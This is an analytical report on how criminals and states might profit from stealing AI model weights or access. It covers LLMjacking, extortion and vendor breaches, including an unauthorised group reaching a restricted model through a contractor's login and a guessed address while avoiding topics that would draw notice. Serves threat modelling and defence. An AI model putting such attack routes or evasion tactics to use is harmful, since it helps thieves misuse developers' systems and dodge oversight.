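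Weights are easier to demonstrate. The seller can run the model on a rented machine and let the buyer question it, and the answers reveal almost nothing of the file. This eases Arrow's problem, but a seller without the weights could fake the demonstration by passing the buyer's questions to the developer's real service through a stolen account. Criminals already resell access this way, and *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) notes that one such reseller had rebranded several leading models.

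The buyer could rule out a relay by asking for something the paid service doesn't offer, such as a run on a computer with no internet connection. An unreleased model would be harder to fake because there is no public service to relay.

A convincing demonstration proves that the seller has the weights, but the two sides still have to make the exchange. Because part of a model is worth so little, the seller could hand over 90% of the file, let the buyer check its size and structure, and keep the rest until the money arrives. Someone who did that with customer records would have given away most of their value. The buyer would still have to trust that the last 10% is genuine, and nothing would stop the seller from selling the whole file again to someone else.

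Cheating can ruin a market for stolen data. Researchers used to measure the underground economy by adding up the asking prices for stolen card numbers and passwords in public chat channels. Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft Research argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) that these sums made little sense, because the channels were full of cheats who took payment and delivered nothing useful. Buyers who can't tell a cheat from an honest thief will pay only a low price. A thief with good card numbers can then make more by using them than by selling them, so the good numbers leave the market. Herley and Florêncio thought most of the profit went to gangs whose members knew one another and didn't need to trade with strangers.

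The Coinbase breach fits their account, if the self-described hacker told the truth. He said his team gave the records to partners for a share of the proceeds, so it didn't have to sell them on a forum. Nobody has publicly described a similar network for model weights, so a thief would probably have to start by approaching strangers.

### What TeamPCP asked for stolen code

The closest thing to a public price for a stolen model is a May 2026 listing for code from the French developer Mistral AI. An account using the name of TeamPCP, a hacking group that hides password-stealing software in free programming tools, offered about 450 code repositories (project folders) for $25,000. According to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, the seller described roughly 5 gigabytes of material on training, fine-tuning, inference and future projects.

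The seller posted a list of repository names but no samples or technical proof, and asked buyers to check the group's identity against its earlier attacks. A seller who can't show the goods can get around Arrow's problem by offering a reputation instead, but this works less well for a thief who has never sold anything before.

Other terms of the offer would have held the price down. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group said the price was negotiable, invited Mistral to buy the files itself, and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody bought within a week. Anyone who only wanted to read the code had a good reason to wait. For $25,000, a buyer would get the files before others did, or Mistral could prevent their publication, but only if the group kept its promise to sell to a single buyer.

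Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system and had briefly contaminated some of the software packages it gives to customers. It said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and that the attackers had not compromised its hosted services, the user data it manages, or its research and testing environments. It did not confirm the seller's description of the files on offer.

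Later that month, TeamPCP copied about 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub, a company that stores other companies' code, after a malicious add-on infected an employee's computer. The group reportedly offered them for sale for more than $50,000, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026). At $50,000, the price would be about $13 per repository, compared with $56 for Mistral's.

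These prices seem very low for the internal code of two important companies, but they are weak evidence of what model weights would sell for. They are asking prices, and neither TechRadar nor Sophos reports a sale. If Herley and Florêncio are right, a low price on a public forum reflects buyers' distrust as much as the value of the goods. Code also differs from weights, since a buyer can't run a model with only the program that trained it. And Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so even a genuine set of its weights might have sold for little. The prices do suggest that a group with access to an AI developer's private code saw no quick way to get millions of dollars for it.

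### Extorting the developer

The developer is the only buyer that can verify the stolen weights immediately. A thief can send it a small piece of the file, which is useless to anyone else, and the developer can compare that piece with its own copy. Extortion therefore avoids Arrow's problem. It also requires no chips or engineers, only the file and an anonymous way to send messages and receive money.

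Coinbase defused a $20 million demand by announcing the breach itself, but that wouldn't work against a threat to publish weights. Even if a developer announces the theft of its best model, the thief can still post the weights online, where competitors and criminals could download them.

A developer that pays the thief can't check that every copy has been deleted, and the thief could take the money and still sell the weights. Other criminals would also learn from the payment that weights are worth stealing. The theft of a leading model would probably draw much more attention from police and intelligence agencies than the theft of customer records.

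Criminals have already tried this with less prominent models. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes a case in which attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to release them unless it paid. In another case, attackers took source code, prompts, model scripts and passwords from a company that generates media with AI, and used them for extortion. Mitchell, relaying Google's account, doesn't say whether either victim paid. In the healthcare case, the attackers might have made the same threat with the drug research alone.

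An extortionist doesn't have to copy the weights. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack by an AI agent it calls JadePuffer. The ransomware encrypts about 180 types of file, including the common formats for model weights, and has no means of copying them out, so limits on outgoing traffic wouldn't stop it. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Sysdig's estimate that redoing the lost training would cost $75,000 to $500,000 per model. That would hurt a small company with poor backups. The attack would matter much less to a developer that keeps its models in several clouds, because encrypting one copy leaves the others working.

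A thief could also try to make money from the publicity. In August 2026, someone calling themselves CyberLeek published stolen footage of the unreleased video game Grand Theft Auto VI. According to *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026), they launched a cryptocurrency token, marked the videos with a link to buy it and offered advertising space on future leaks. The game's publisher sought court subpoenas to identify the leaker, whose websites soon went offline. An unreleased AI model might attract a similar audience, but a leaker who depends on attention is also easier for investigators to find.

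### Running a paid service

A thief could keep the weights and charge people to use the model. The customers would be people the developer refuses to serve, people who want a model without safeguards, and people looking for a discount.

Hardware costs would make it difficult to profit from running a stolen model. At Runpod's price for B300s, the 64 chips that Moonshot AI recommends as a minimum for serving Kimi K3 would cost about $575 an hour, or $5 million a year. A closed model of similar size would need comparable hardware. Duggan reports that Jet Night, a criminal service that resells stolen access, advertised unlimited use for about $60 a month, against $100 to $250 for a comparable legitimate plan. At $60 a month, a service that paid for its own 64 chips would need about 6,900 subscribers to cover the hardware alone. A smaller service could start with fewer chips, but it would pay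 more per answer.

Such a service would compete with legitimate hosts of open-weight models, whose customers have no legal worries, and with resellers like Jet Night, who pay nothing for their computing. It could attract people who want capabilities only the stolen model has, but it would have to advertise to find them, and a service with thousands of customers and dozens of rented chips is hard to hide. The developer could buy a subscription, recognize its model from the answers, and ask the police to find the machines.

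Hackers can also use a victim's hardware, which would remove the largest cost. Mitchell describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account, started machines there and asked for a larger allowance of graphics chips. In principle, such an intruder could load stolen weights onto those machines. But the victim would probably notice a bill for 64 chips, and the service would stop when they did.

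### Using the model for further crime

A thief who uses the model for fraud or hacking can make money from the victims without finding customers for the model. Many criminals want AI help with such crimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers hacking, scam and fraud operations, among others, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Someone with their own copy of the weights could continue without Anthropic shutting them down.

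The profit from stealing weights is only what the stolen model earns beyond the best alternative, which may be free. A fraudster who wants convincing emails can download an open-weight model and run it without any developer watching. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, of already running AI models inside clouds it has broken into. Techzine adds that these are open-weight models and that the group uses them to escape monitoring by commercial AI services, so it didn't need to steal a model to get that privacy.

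A stolen model would be most valuable for crimes where a small advantage in ability matters a lot, such as finding unknown flaws in software that guards large sums of money. Stealing one of those sums could pay for a year's hardware. It is hard to estimate how much better than open models the stolen model would have to be, and its advantage shrinks with each release of a good open model.

### Stealing paid access instead

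Criminals who use LLMjacking don't need to steal the weights or pay for hardware. Sysdig dates the practice to May 2024 and says it has since grown into an underground market. *The Rise of LLMJacking*, which Google published with its incident-response business Mandiant on 2 November 2026, describes cases that Mandiant investigated.

The attacker usually starts with a password, access key or login token, often one that a programmer accidentally left in public code. The attacker tests it with a tiny request that is unlikely to set off an alarm, then tries to gain more permissions. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes several cases in which the victim had never used its cloud provider's AI models and the attackers switched them on. One group created accounts and soon deleted them, while watching the billing page to see how much it was costing the victim.

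Google and Mandiant saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access (quoted in Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks, which runs models for other companies, linked its own breaches to the same wave of attacks. In a separate case from May 2026, the security company CrowdStrike counted nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes (Business Standard, 2026).

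Even organisations that work closely with AI developers can be slow to notice a theft. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to publicly available models. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that they used $600,000 of credits over several weeks before anyone realised, though METR wasn't paying for the credits. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

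Thieves earn much less than their victims are billed. Jet Night ran up almost $1 million in costs for one victim but charged its customers about $60 a month, so it would have needed nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much. Resellers who charge by use may earn a larger share of the bill. Techzine reports that an earlier LLMjacking campaign resold access at 40% to 60% below the retail price, so $100,000 of stolen use would bring in $40,000 to $60,000 if the thieves could sell all of it. Google's figures also come from large cases it chose to publish, and Duggan points out that Google gave no averages or total number of victims.

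Selling stolen access has problems too. Resellers constantly need new keys to replace the ones that victims cancel, and Jet Night has posted outage notices to its customers. But a buyer can test stolen access for a few cents and pay one month at a time, so Arrow's problem hardly arises and a dishonest seller can't take much.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that criminals have also begun to specialise, as the Coinbase hackers did, with some breaking in and others reselling the access. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, the older practice of secretly using victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mitchell reports that the average price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, which suggests demand has grown faster than supply.

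### Comparing the options

A simple formula helps to compare these options:

Expected profit = P(getting the goods) × P(getting paid, given that the thief has them) × payment − cost of the attempt

The probabilities in the table are invented, and so are most of the sums. The payment here is what remains after later expenses such as hardware. An attempt on closed weights costs $500,000, half the budget RAND assumes for a crime syndicate, and succeeds 1% of the time, five times the chance per attempt in the earlier example of a breach at an ordinary vendor. The extortion payment is the amount demanded from Coinbase. The paid service collects $60 a month from each of 10,000 subscribers for a year, minus $5 million for hardware. For stolen access, the attempt costs $1,000 and the thief earns $10,000, a tenth of a $100,000 bill.

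| Option | Cost of attempt | Chance of getting the goods | Chance of getting paid | Payment | Expected profit per attempt | Expected income if the thief already has the goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the weights | $500,000 | 1% | 20% | $1 million | −$498,000 | $200,000 |
| Extort the developer | $500,000 | 1% | 10% | $20 million | −$480,000 | $2 million |
| Run a paid service | $500,000 | 1% | 20% | $2.2 million | −$495,600 | $440,000 |
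| Commit further crimes | $500,000 | 1% | 50% | $1 million | −$495,000 | $500,000 |
| Steal paid access | $1,000 | 20% | 80% | $10,000 | $600 | $8,000 |

On these assumptions, every plan that starts with stealing weights loses nearly all the money spent on it. Stealing access makes only $600 an attempt, but the thief can repeat it. A group that spent the same $500,000 on 500 attempts would expect to make $300,000, and it would have some income from the first week.

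But once a thief has the weights, the cost of getting them no longer matters, and all four ways of using them are worth far more than a stolen key (last column). So a criminal who would never set out to steal a model might still take one after breaking into a host for some other reason. The healthcare theft could have happened this way. A forecast based only on what criminals plan to steal would miss such cases.

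The result depends most on the chance of getting the weights. Extortion would break even if that chance were 25%. In the earlier example of an inference host with weights on its own machines, the chance was 5% per attempt, and extortion would break even if an attempt cost $100,000. The formula leaves out the risk of prison. Including it would lower every figure, probably most for extortion and a paid service, because both require the thief to stay in contact with people who may be helping the police.

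### When stolen weights could pay much more

The payments in the table may be far too low for a developer's newest closed model. A developer whose best model appeared as a free download would lose sales and its lead over competitors. If there were a 10% chance that the developer would pay $200 million, roughly the reported training cost of Gemini Ultra, to prevent this, the threat would be worth $20 million to the thief on average. A $500,000 attempt would then break even with a 2.5% chance of getting the weights.

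The developer's best reason for refusing to pay a ransom is that it can't trust the thief to keep the model private. But the model will lose much of its value as better ones appear, so the developer doesn't need it to stay private forever. A thief could ask for monthly instalments, which would give them a reason to keep their promise, though each payment would give investigators another chance to trace the money.

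An insider could also expect to profit, even without a larger payment. An engineer at a host might spend $5,000 on an attempt, and even with a 1% chance of success, the $20 million demand would give an expected profit of $15,000. That is a poor return for risking a long prison sentence, but someone with large debts or a grudge might not weigh the risk carefully.

A state might pay well too. It could test the model on its own machines before paying, might already have the chips to run it, and could protect the seller from arrest. If a state offered $50 million and the thief had a 30% chance of collecting it, an attempt costing $500,000 would break even with a 3.3% chance of success. Some hackers sell to governments. But a seller would have little protection if the state took the file and refused to pay, and a capable state might prefer to steal the weights itself.

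Accusations of large-scale distillation suggest that someone would want a stolen model. Anthropic accused seven China-based AI labs of copying Claude's abilities through fake accounts and networks of intermediaries, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies and alleged that the Chinese government may have known, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026).

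A company willing to do that might also buy stolen weights, but distillation is a reason to offer less for them. It gives a rival some of the same abilities without a deal with a thief, and the rival can put the results into its own model. Mitchell reports that Google has seen campaigns of more than 100 million prompts against its models. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported frequent attempts by private firms to extract the abilities of Google's models, but no direct attacks on frontier models by the advanced hacking groups usually associated with states.

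## What have breaches at AI developers' vendors exposed?

Four incidents between November 2025 and October 2026 give direct evidence of what attackers get from the AI industry's vendors. Three involved firms that work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The fourth was at Fireworks AI, which runs models for thousands of other companies, and is the only one in which intruders reportedly reached model weights.

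### Mixpanel: account details

In November 2025, OpenAI told users of its API that an attacker had copied some of their details from Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI had used to measure use of the website where programmers manage their accounts. Mixpanel said that on 8 November it had detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages, which criminals use to trick employees into giving away their logins.

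The stolen data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser types and account IDs. OpenAI said the attacker did not get any chats, passwords, access keys or payment details, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

OpenAI did not name the attacker. In December, the extortion group ShinyHunters threatened another Mixpanel customer, the pornography site Pornhub, over viewing records that the group said came from Mixpanel. Mixpanel disputed that the records came from the November breach. A financial motive for that breach is therefore likely but unproven.

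The OpenAI data was much less useful for fraud than Coinbase's, since it had no balances, transactions or identity documents. It could still help an attacker write a convincing email to a programmer who uses OpenAI's models, who might then hand over an access key that the attacker could use for LLMjacking. The breach would not lead to the weights, because an analytics firm that counts website visits has no reason to connect to the machines that hold them.

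### Mercor: training data and source code

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade training examples for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Attackers breached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free program that lets one application send requests to many companies' models.

TeamPCP, the group whose name later appeared on the offer of Mistral's code, first tampered with a free security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically whenever they prepared a new version, so the tampered scanner gave the attackers the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March 2026 they published two poisoned versions, which searched any computer that installed them for passwords and cloud access keys. These versions were available for only a few hours, but many companies install new versions of software like this automatically.

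Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise, so the attackers did not need to single it out. In RAND's terms, the attack was untargeted at first, and the thieves could decide afterwards which victims were worth more effort.

Mercor confirmed the security incident and its connection to LiteLLM, and said it had acted quickly to contain the damage and hired outside investigators. A group using the name Lapsus$, which several sets of criminals have used over the years, offered the stolen data for sale. It claimed to have nearly a terabyte of source code, a database of more than 200 gigabytes, and about three terabytes of video and other files. Mercor did not confirm those figures when the claim appeared. It is unclear how Lapsus$ was connected to TeamPCP, but the offer to sell the data makes it fairly clear that the motive was financial.

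Wired reported in April 2026 that Meta had paused all its work with Mercor while it investigated the breach. OpenAI kept its projects going but was looking into whether the breach had exposed its training data. It said the incident did not affect its users' data. Meta's pause doesn't prove that the thieves got anything important about its models, because a company has good reason to stop sending a vendor more data until it knows what was stolen.

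The developers worried that Mercor's files could show competitors how they train their models. Instructions to contractors can reveal which skills a developer is trying to improve, and a marking guide shows what it counts as a good answer. This is close to what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic secrets. Training data also meets more of the four conditions from the Coinbase case than weights do. Contractors have to open it to do their jobs, and anyone can read a single marking guide without the rest of the files or any special hardware. But few people other than a rival developer could make much money from it, so a thief would still have trouble finding a buyer.

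Neither Mercor nor the thieves reported that any developer's weights were stolen. The thieves said most of what they took was video and other files.

### Claude Mythos Preview: use of a restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, so it gave access only to selected organisations for defensive use. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

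The group met in a private Discord channel where people looked for information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's models. The group also guessed where to find Mythos Preview online, based on the pattern Anthropic had used for its other models. According to Bloomberg, details from the Mercor breach helped them guess.

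Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments, the computer systems the vendor used to work with Anthropic's models. It had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's own systems.

The group's reported motive was to try out new models, not to make money. Bloomberg's source said that the group didn't want to cause harm. Its members reportedly avoided asking Mythos Preview about cybersecurity, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. The source has an obvious interest in making the group look harmless, but there is no report of the group selling access or demanding a ransom.

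The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which were good evidence that it could use the model. But a demonstration can't show that someone has the weights, because a seller could relay a buyer's questions to the developer's real service. Nothing in the reports suggests that the group had the weights or tried to get them. It sent prompts to Anthropic's model and read the answers, as the vendor's own staff could. Anthropic could therefore watch what the group did, once it knew where to look, and could block its access.

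The unauthorised use was already a serious failure because Anthropic had restricted the model over what it could do. A group that wanted to attack a bank would have had the same access. It is uncertain whether such a group could have done much damage before Anthropic noticed, but the actual group apparently went unnoticed for about two weeks by avoiding suspicious subjects.

### How the Mercor theft helped the Mythos group

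The people who stole Mercor's data wanted to sell it, while the Discord group wanted to use a model it wasn't allowed to use. The group had no reported part in the Mercor breach but benefited from it within weeks.

The naming pattern for web addresses that helped the group was also quite different from what the thieves were advertising. It might take up one line in terabytes of files, and a criminal looking for passports or source code would probably ignore it. Its value depended on the group also having a member with a contractor's login. The right address alone might have led only to a login page, and the contractor might not have found the model without it. The public reports don't show how much the pattern and the login each contributed, or whether the group could have guessed the pattern anyway.

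If each breach exposes information that others can use, later attackers have a better chance of gaining a foothold. After a vendor breach, a developer can change a stolen password more easily than it can change how it names its systems, organises its projects or divides work among its contractors, so a stolen description of these things may stay useful for years.

The motive for a breach is therefore a poor guide to who will eventually use the results. A forecaster who classified the Mercor breach as criminals stealing personal data would have been right about the category but missed the consequence that mattered most to Anthropic. That consequence still fell far short of the theft of weights. Both footholds were at firms that used Anthropic's models through an interface, and knowing a model's web address does little to help someone copy its weights.

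### Fireworks AI: incomplete models

Fireworks is an inference host with more than 10,000 customers. It sells access to open-weight models and also lets customers train models on its machines. The weights worth protecting there are those that customers have changed or trained.

Fireworks AI has described two intrusions. On 6 October 2026 it found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's first bulletin with the update it published on 9 November. In the first bulletin, Fireworks said the intruder had reached settings for evaluation jobs (automated tests of a model) in a limited number of customers' accounts. Some of those settings contained access keys and login tokens that customers had stored there. Fireworks said then that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference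 traffic.

The second intrusion came through one of Fireworks' vendors, a cloud provider that hosted its research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder used it to get into the development machines and run an unauthorized program. A person familiar with the matter said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal. The number of files is weak evidence of whether they included weights, because a large model may take up only a few hundred files while a set of chat records can take up thousands.

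In the November update, Fireworks said the damage was wider than it had first thought. It had found that the breach affected customers' account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Secrets here are passwords, keys and tokens.

#### Which intrusion exposed the models?

Reports of the update differ on which breach exposed which data. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the investigation of the early-October breach. Greig says the first attack took account information, billing information and secrets, and mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" only after describing the second. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, lists the data exposed in both intrusions together.

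The early-October intrusion is more likely to have exposed the incomplete models. Claims Journal explicitly links the two, and two other summaries of the update, by David and in Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), mention the models before the events of 23 and 24 October. Greig's sentence about AI-related data could refer to both breaches. But Fireworks said that the second intrusion had led to "additional customer data impact", which could include more models.

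If the first intrusion exposed the models, the attackers reached them with credentials stolen from the host, and Fireworks has not explained how they got those credentials. If the second intrusion exposed them, the attackers came through a vendor's vendor, a cloud provider that a customer might never have heard of even after carefully checking Fireworks' security.

#### What Fireworks has and has not said about the models

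Fireworks' phrase "incomplete models" could mean models still in training or finished models of which the intruder reached only a part. David describes them as incomplete model weights. 杨 uses a Chinese word that means "unfinished", which suggests the models were still in training. Claims Journal, Greig and 杨 don't identify the customers who owned the models or give the models' sizes, and Fireworks described the number of accounts only as limited. There isn't enough public information to say how useful the files would be to a thief.

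It is also unclear whether the intruders copied the models. Greig writes that hackers stole data, but Fireworks itself used the word "impact", and 杨 says that the intruders accessed the data illegally. The attackers gained a foothold and reached some form of weights. They probably copied the model files too, since they plainly copied other customer data, but the accounts of the update don't confirm it.

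Bot Mutiny reports that Fireworks found no effect on its inference service or on two other products, one of which customers use for training. If so, the attackers reached the incomplete models somewhere other than the systems that answer users' requests. A host may keep weights in several places, since developers and hosts store copies during training, between training runs and while they test a model. An intruder needs to find only the least protected copy. According to 杨, Fireworks responded by moving some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra protection for networks and storage, and by temporarily stopping customers from uploading and downloading certain datasets themselves.

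#### The attackers' motive

Fireworks said evidence linked the early-October intrusion to a financially motivated group engaged in LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny notes that this attribution is the company's own. According to Claims Journal, Fireworks did not say who was responsible for the 24 October intrusion. The update, as quoted by Greig, refers to "the unauthorized third party" when describing that second intrusion, which may mean Fireworks thought the same people were responsible, but the wording is weak evidence for this.

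If the attribution is right, a group looking for access to resell reached customers' models. Criminals seemed most likely to obtain weights this way, while looking for something else. The breach doesn't show that the group wanted the models. Access keys were worth money immediately, and there is no public report of anyone trying to sell the models or use them for extortion.

### How far the Fireworks intrusion spread

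Most of the known harm fell on Fireworks' customers, and it involved ordinary data. On 7 October, a day after Fireworks noticed the misuse of its credentials, someone used valid Fireworks credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud storage area that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts didn't go off, and it cut the connection on 9 October, when Fireworks told it about the problem. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) puts the number of people affected at more than 149,000, over twice as many as in the Coinbase breach.

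The breach at Fireworks exposed transcripts of conversations with the AI assistant made by Notion, a productivity software company. Notion had used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to sort conversations by subject, so that customers could see how their staff used AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that the breach affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. The transcripts were worth more to a thief than the open models that Notion ran at Fireworks.

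The attack on Cursor, which makes a program for writing code with AI, went through the most stages. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes them:

1. The attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, and used it to copy records of coding sessions from a storage area that the two companies shared. Cursor had permission to train models on these records.
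2. A few of the records contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. With these, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor's staff used.
3. Those services gave the attacker archived source code, customer support messages and further credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen credential to put a malicious copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a server that supplied extensions to Cursor users. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 people may have received it.

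Anthropic had not published the malicious copy, and Cursor said the attack did not exploit a flaw in Anthropic's product. Cursor also said the attacker never reached its production systems or the separate system it uses to release its own app.

The key to the shared storage allowed its holder only to read files, but those files contained other keys, so read-only access didn't limit the damage as it normally would. The same could happen at a vendor that has no weights but holds records of how a developer's engineers work. Attackers could also use a poisoned coding tool, since engineers at AI developers use such tools and may have more access than any vendor does.

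David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion. The dates are consistent with one intrusion and each company points to Fireworks, but more than one group could have used the stolen credentials, especially if the first group sold them.

### How much weight the companies' statements can bear

Two of the Fireworks disclosures became more serious as investigators learned more. Fireworks first said it had no evidence that intruders had accessed customers' models, but a month later it reported that some of them were affected. On 2 November, it told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which Notion found to be artificial test data. On 6 November, Fireworks said they might also have accessed customers' data, and on 8 November it confirmed which data they had accessed. By then, Notion had disconnected from Fireworks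 and deleted everything it stored there. This protected Notion against further theft but couldn't recover what the intruders already had.

Early statements about the other incidents deserve the same caution. Anthropic made its statement about Mythos Preview while it was still investigating, and Mercor made its statement before it could have examined several terabytes of files. OpenAI's account of the Mixpanel breach is more reliable because OpenAI had received the affected dataset and could check its contents.

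What was exposed in each of the four cases still matches the vendor's job closely enough that later corrections are unlikely to overturn the pattern. The analytics firm exposed account details, the training-data firm exposed its files on people and projects (if the thieves were truthful), the vendor with access to a model exposed the use of that model, and the host exposed some form of weights. None of the four involved a leak by someone a developer had authorised to hold its weights, which is a separate kind of loss.

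| Most sensitive asset reached | Incident | Way in | Attacker and motive | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | Mixpanel, November 2025 | Fraudulent text messages | Unnamed; probably money | None |
| Source code, a database and video, according to the thieves | Mercor, March 2026 | Poisoned versions of LiteLLM | Group using the name Lapsus$; money | None reported |
| Use of a restricted model | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's access and a guessed address, helped by the Mercor leak | Discord group; curiosity, by its own account | None reported |
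| Secrets, datasets and incomplete models | Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Stolen internal credentials, then a breached cloud provider | Group that resells AI access, for the first intrusion; nobody named for the second | Incomplete models; owners and condition not public |

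## Would state services come through the same vendors?

Nobody has publicly linked any of those four breaches to a state service. A state would have different reasons for taking model weights and more ways of getting them, but it could still start with the same vendors.

### How a state's calculation differs

To make money from stolen weights, a criminal has to find a buyer, threaten the developer or run a paid service. A state service can benefit from the model without being paid or having to convince a buyer that the weights are real. It might use the model to search foreign software for flaws or sort through intercepted messages, or pass it to its own country's AI companies.

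A thief earns only what someone will pay for the model, but a state benefits by however much its leaders think the model is worth to the country. RAND puts the budget of an OC4 operation, the kind that many leading state-sponsored groups can mount, at up to $10 million. If the state values the model at $200 million, about the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, a $10 million operation breaks even with a 5% chance of success. If the state thinks the model would get it into an enemy's military networks and values it at $2 billion, a 0.5% chance is enough. A forecaster can't tell from prices on criminal forums which valuation is closer to the truth.

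Stolen weights are especially attractive to a country that is short of chips. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, and reproducing its weights would require that computing power as well as the data and techniques. Running a stolen copy takes far less computing power. The 64 chips that Moonshot AI recommends for serving Kimi K3 would be a heavy expense for a criminal gang, but a government could buy them, or get them through a front company if export rules forbade the sale.

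A state service can also wait longer than criminals can. Criminals need income, so access that produces nothing for a year is a failure for them. A state service pays its staff either way, so it can keep hidden access to a host until the developer puts a model worth stealing there. Patience helps less with the copying itself, because a model that takes 145 days to copy loses value for a state too. But a service that stays hidden can also copy later models.

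The Coinbase criminals looked for employees who were badly paid and easy to reach. A state can be choosier because it can offer and threaten more. It can appeal to someone's patriotism, protect them from arrest, or threaten relatives who live within its borders. It can also encourage a graduate to take a job at a cloud company and ask for nothing until years later. An engineer at a host who would refuse a $50,000 bribe might respond to one of these approaches. So the record of who takes bribes from criminals is a poor guide to whom a state would approach.

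### State intrusions through IT suppliers

For more than a decade, state hackers have been breaking into IT suppliers to reach the suppliers' customers. In December 2018, US prosecutors announced charges against two members of the Chinese hacking group APT10 over a campaign that security researchers call Cloud Hopper. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, the men worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service. From about 2014, the group attacked managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems remotely.

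The group allegedly put malware on a provider's computers, disguised as ordinary system files, and used it to steal administrators' passwords. Those passwords also gave access to machines in the clients' networks, which the provider managed. The hackers packed the data they wanted into encrypted archives and moved it through the computers of the provider or another client before sending it out. A company that watched only for traffic to unfamiliar addresses might have seen nothing odd.

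The clients were in at least 12 countries and included a global financial institution, a biotechnology company, a mining company and a drilling company. The hackers wanted intellectual property and confidential business data. The indictment also alleges that, in an older campaign, the group broke into more than 45 technology companies and US agencies and took hundreds of gigabytes of data. A one-trillion-parameter model stored at 4.5 bits per parameter is also hundreds of gigabytes, though the group collected its data from many victims over several years.

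APT10 also allegedly stole the names, Social Security numbers and salary details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel. Someone who knew only about that theft could easily have taken it for ordinary crime.

Microsoft (2025) reported that Silk Typhoon, another Chinese espionage group, had shifted towards targeting IT suppliers since late 2024. The group stole access keys and passwords from firms that manage privileged logins, cloud applications and cloud data, then used them to enter the systems of those firms' customers. Most of the known victims were in state and local government and the IT industry. The group looked for material on US government policy, legal proceedings, law enforcement investigations and other subjects of interest to China.

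Silk Typhoon used some very simple methods, such as finding corporate passwords leaked on public sites like GitHub. Many LLMjacking cases begin the same way. But Silk Typhoon was also capable of much harder attacks, and in January 2025 it exploited a previously unknown flaw in Ivanti's remote-access software. This let it get into some organisations without first stealing anything from a supplier.

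A vendor can be useful to a state even if it has no connection to the target's own systems, for example if it serves hotels where an AI developer's engineers stay. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes an espionage group, apparently the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, that compromised at least three firms running guest WiFi for hotels. When guests connected, the group could redirect their traffic and try to install malware on their phones and laptops. It was especially interested in people associated with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

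The same group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It seemed particularly interested in the software that lets drones interpret images. The group was willing to steal AI technology and had the skills to take it apart. A thief would need similar skills to run a closed model without its developer's instructions.

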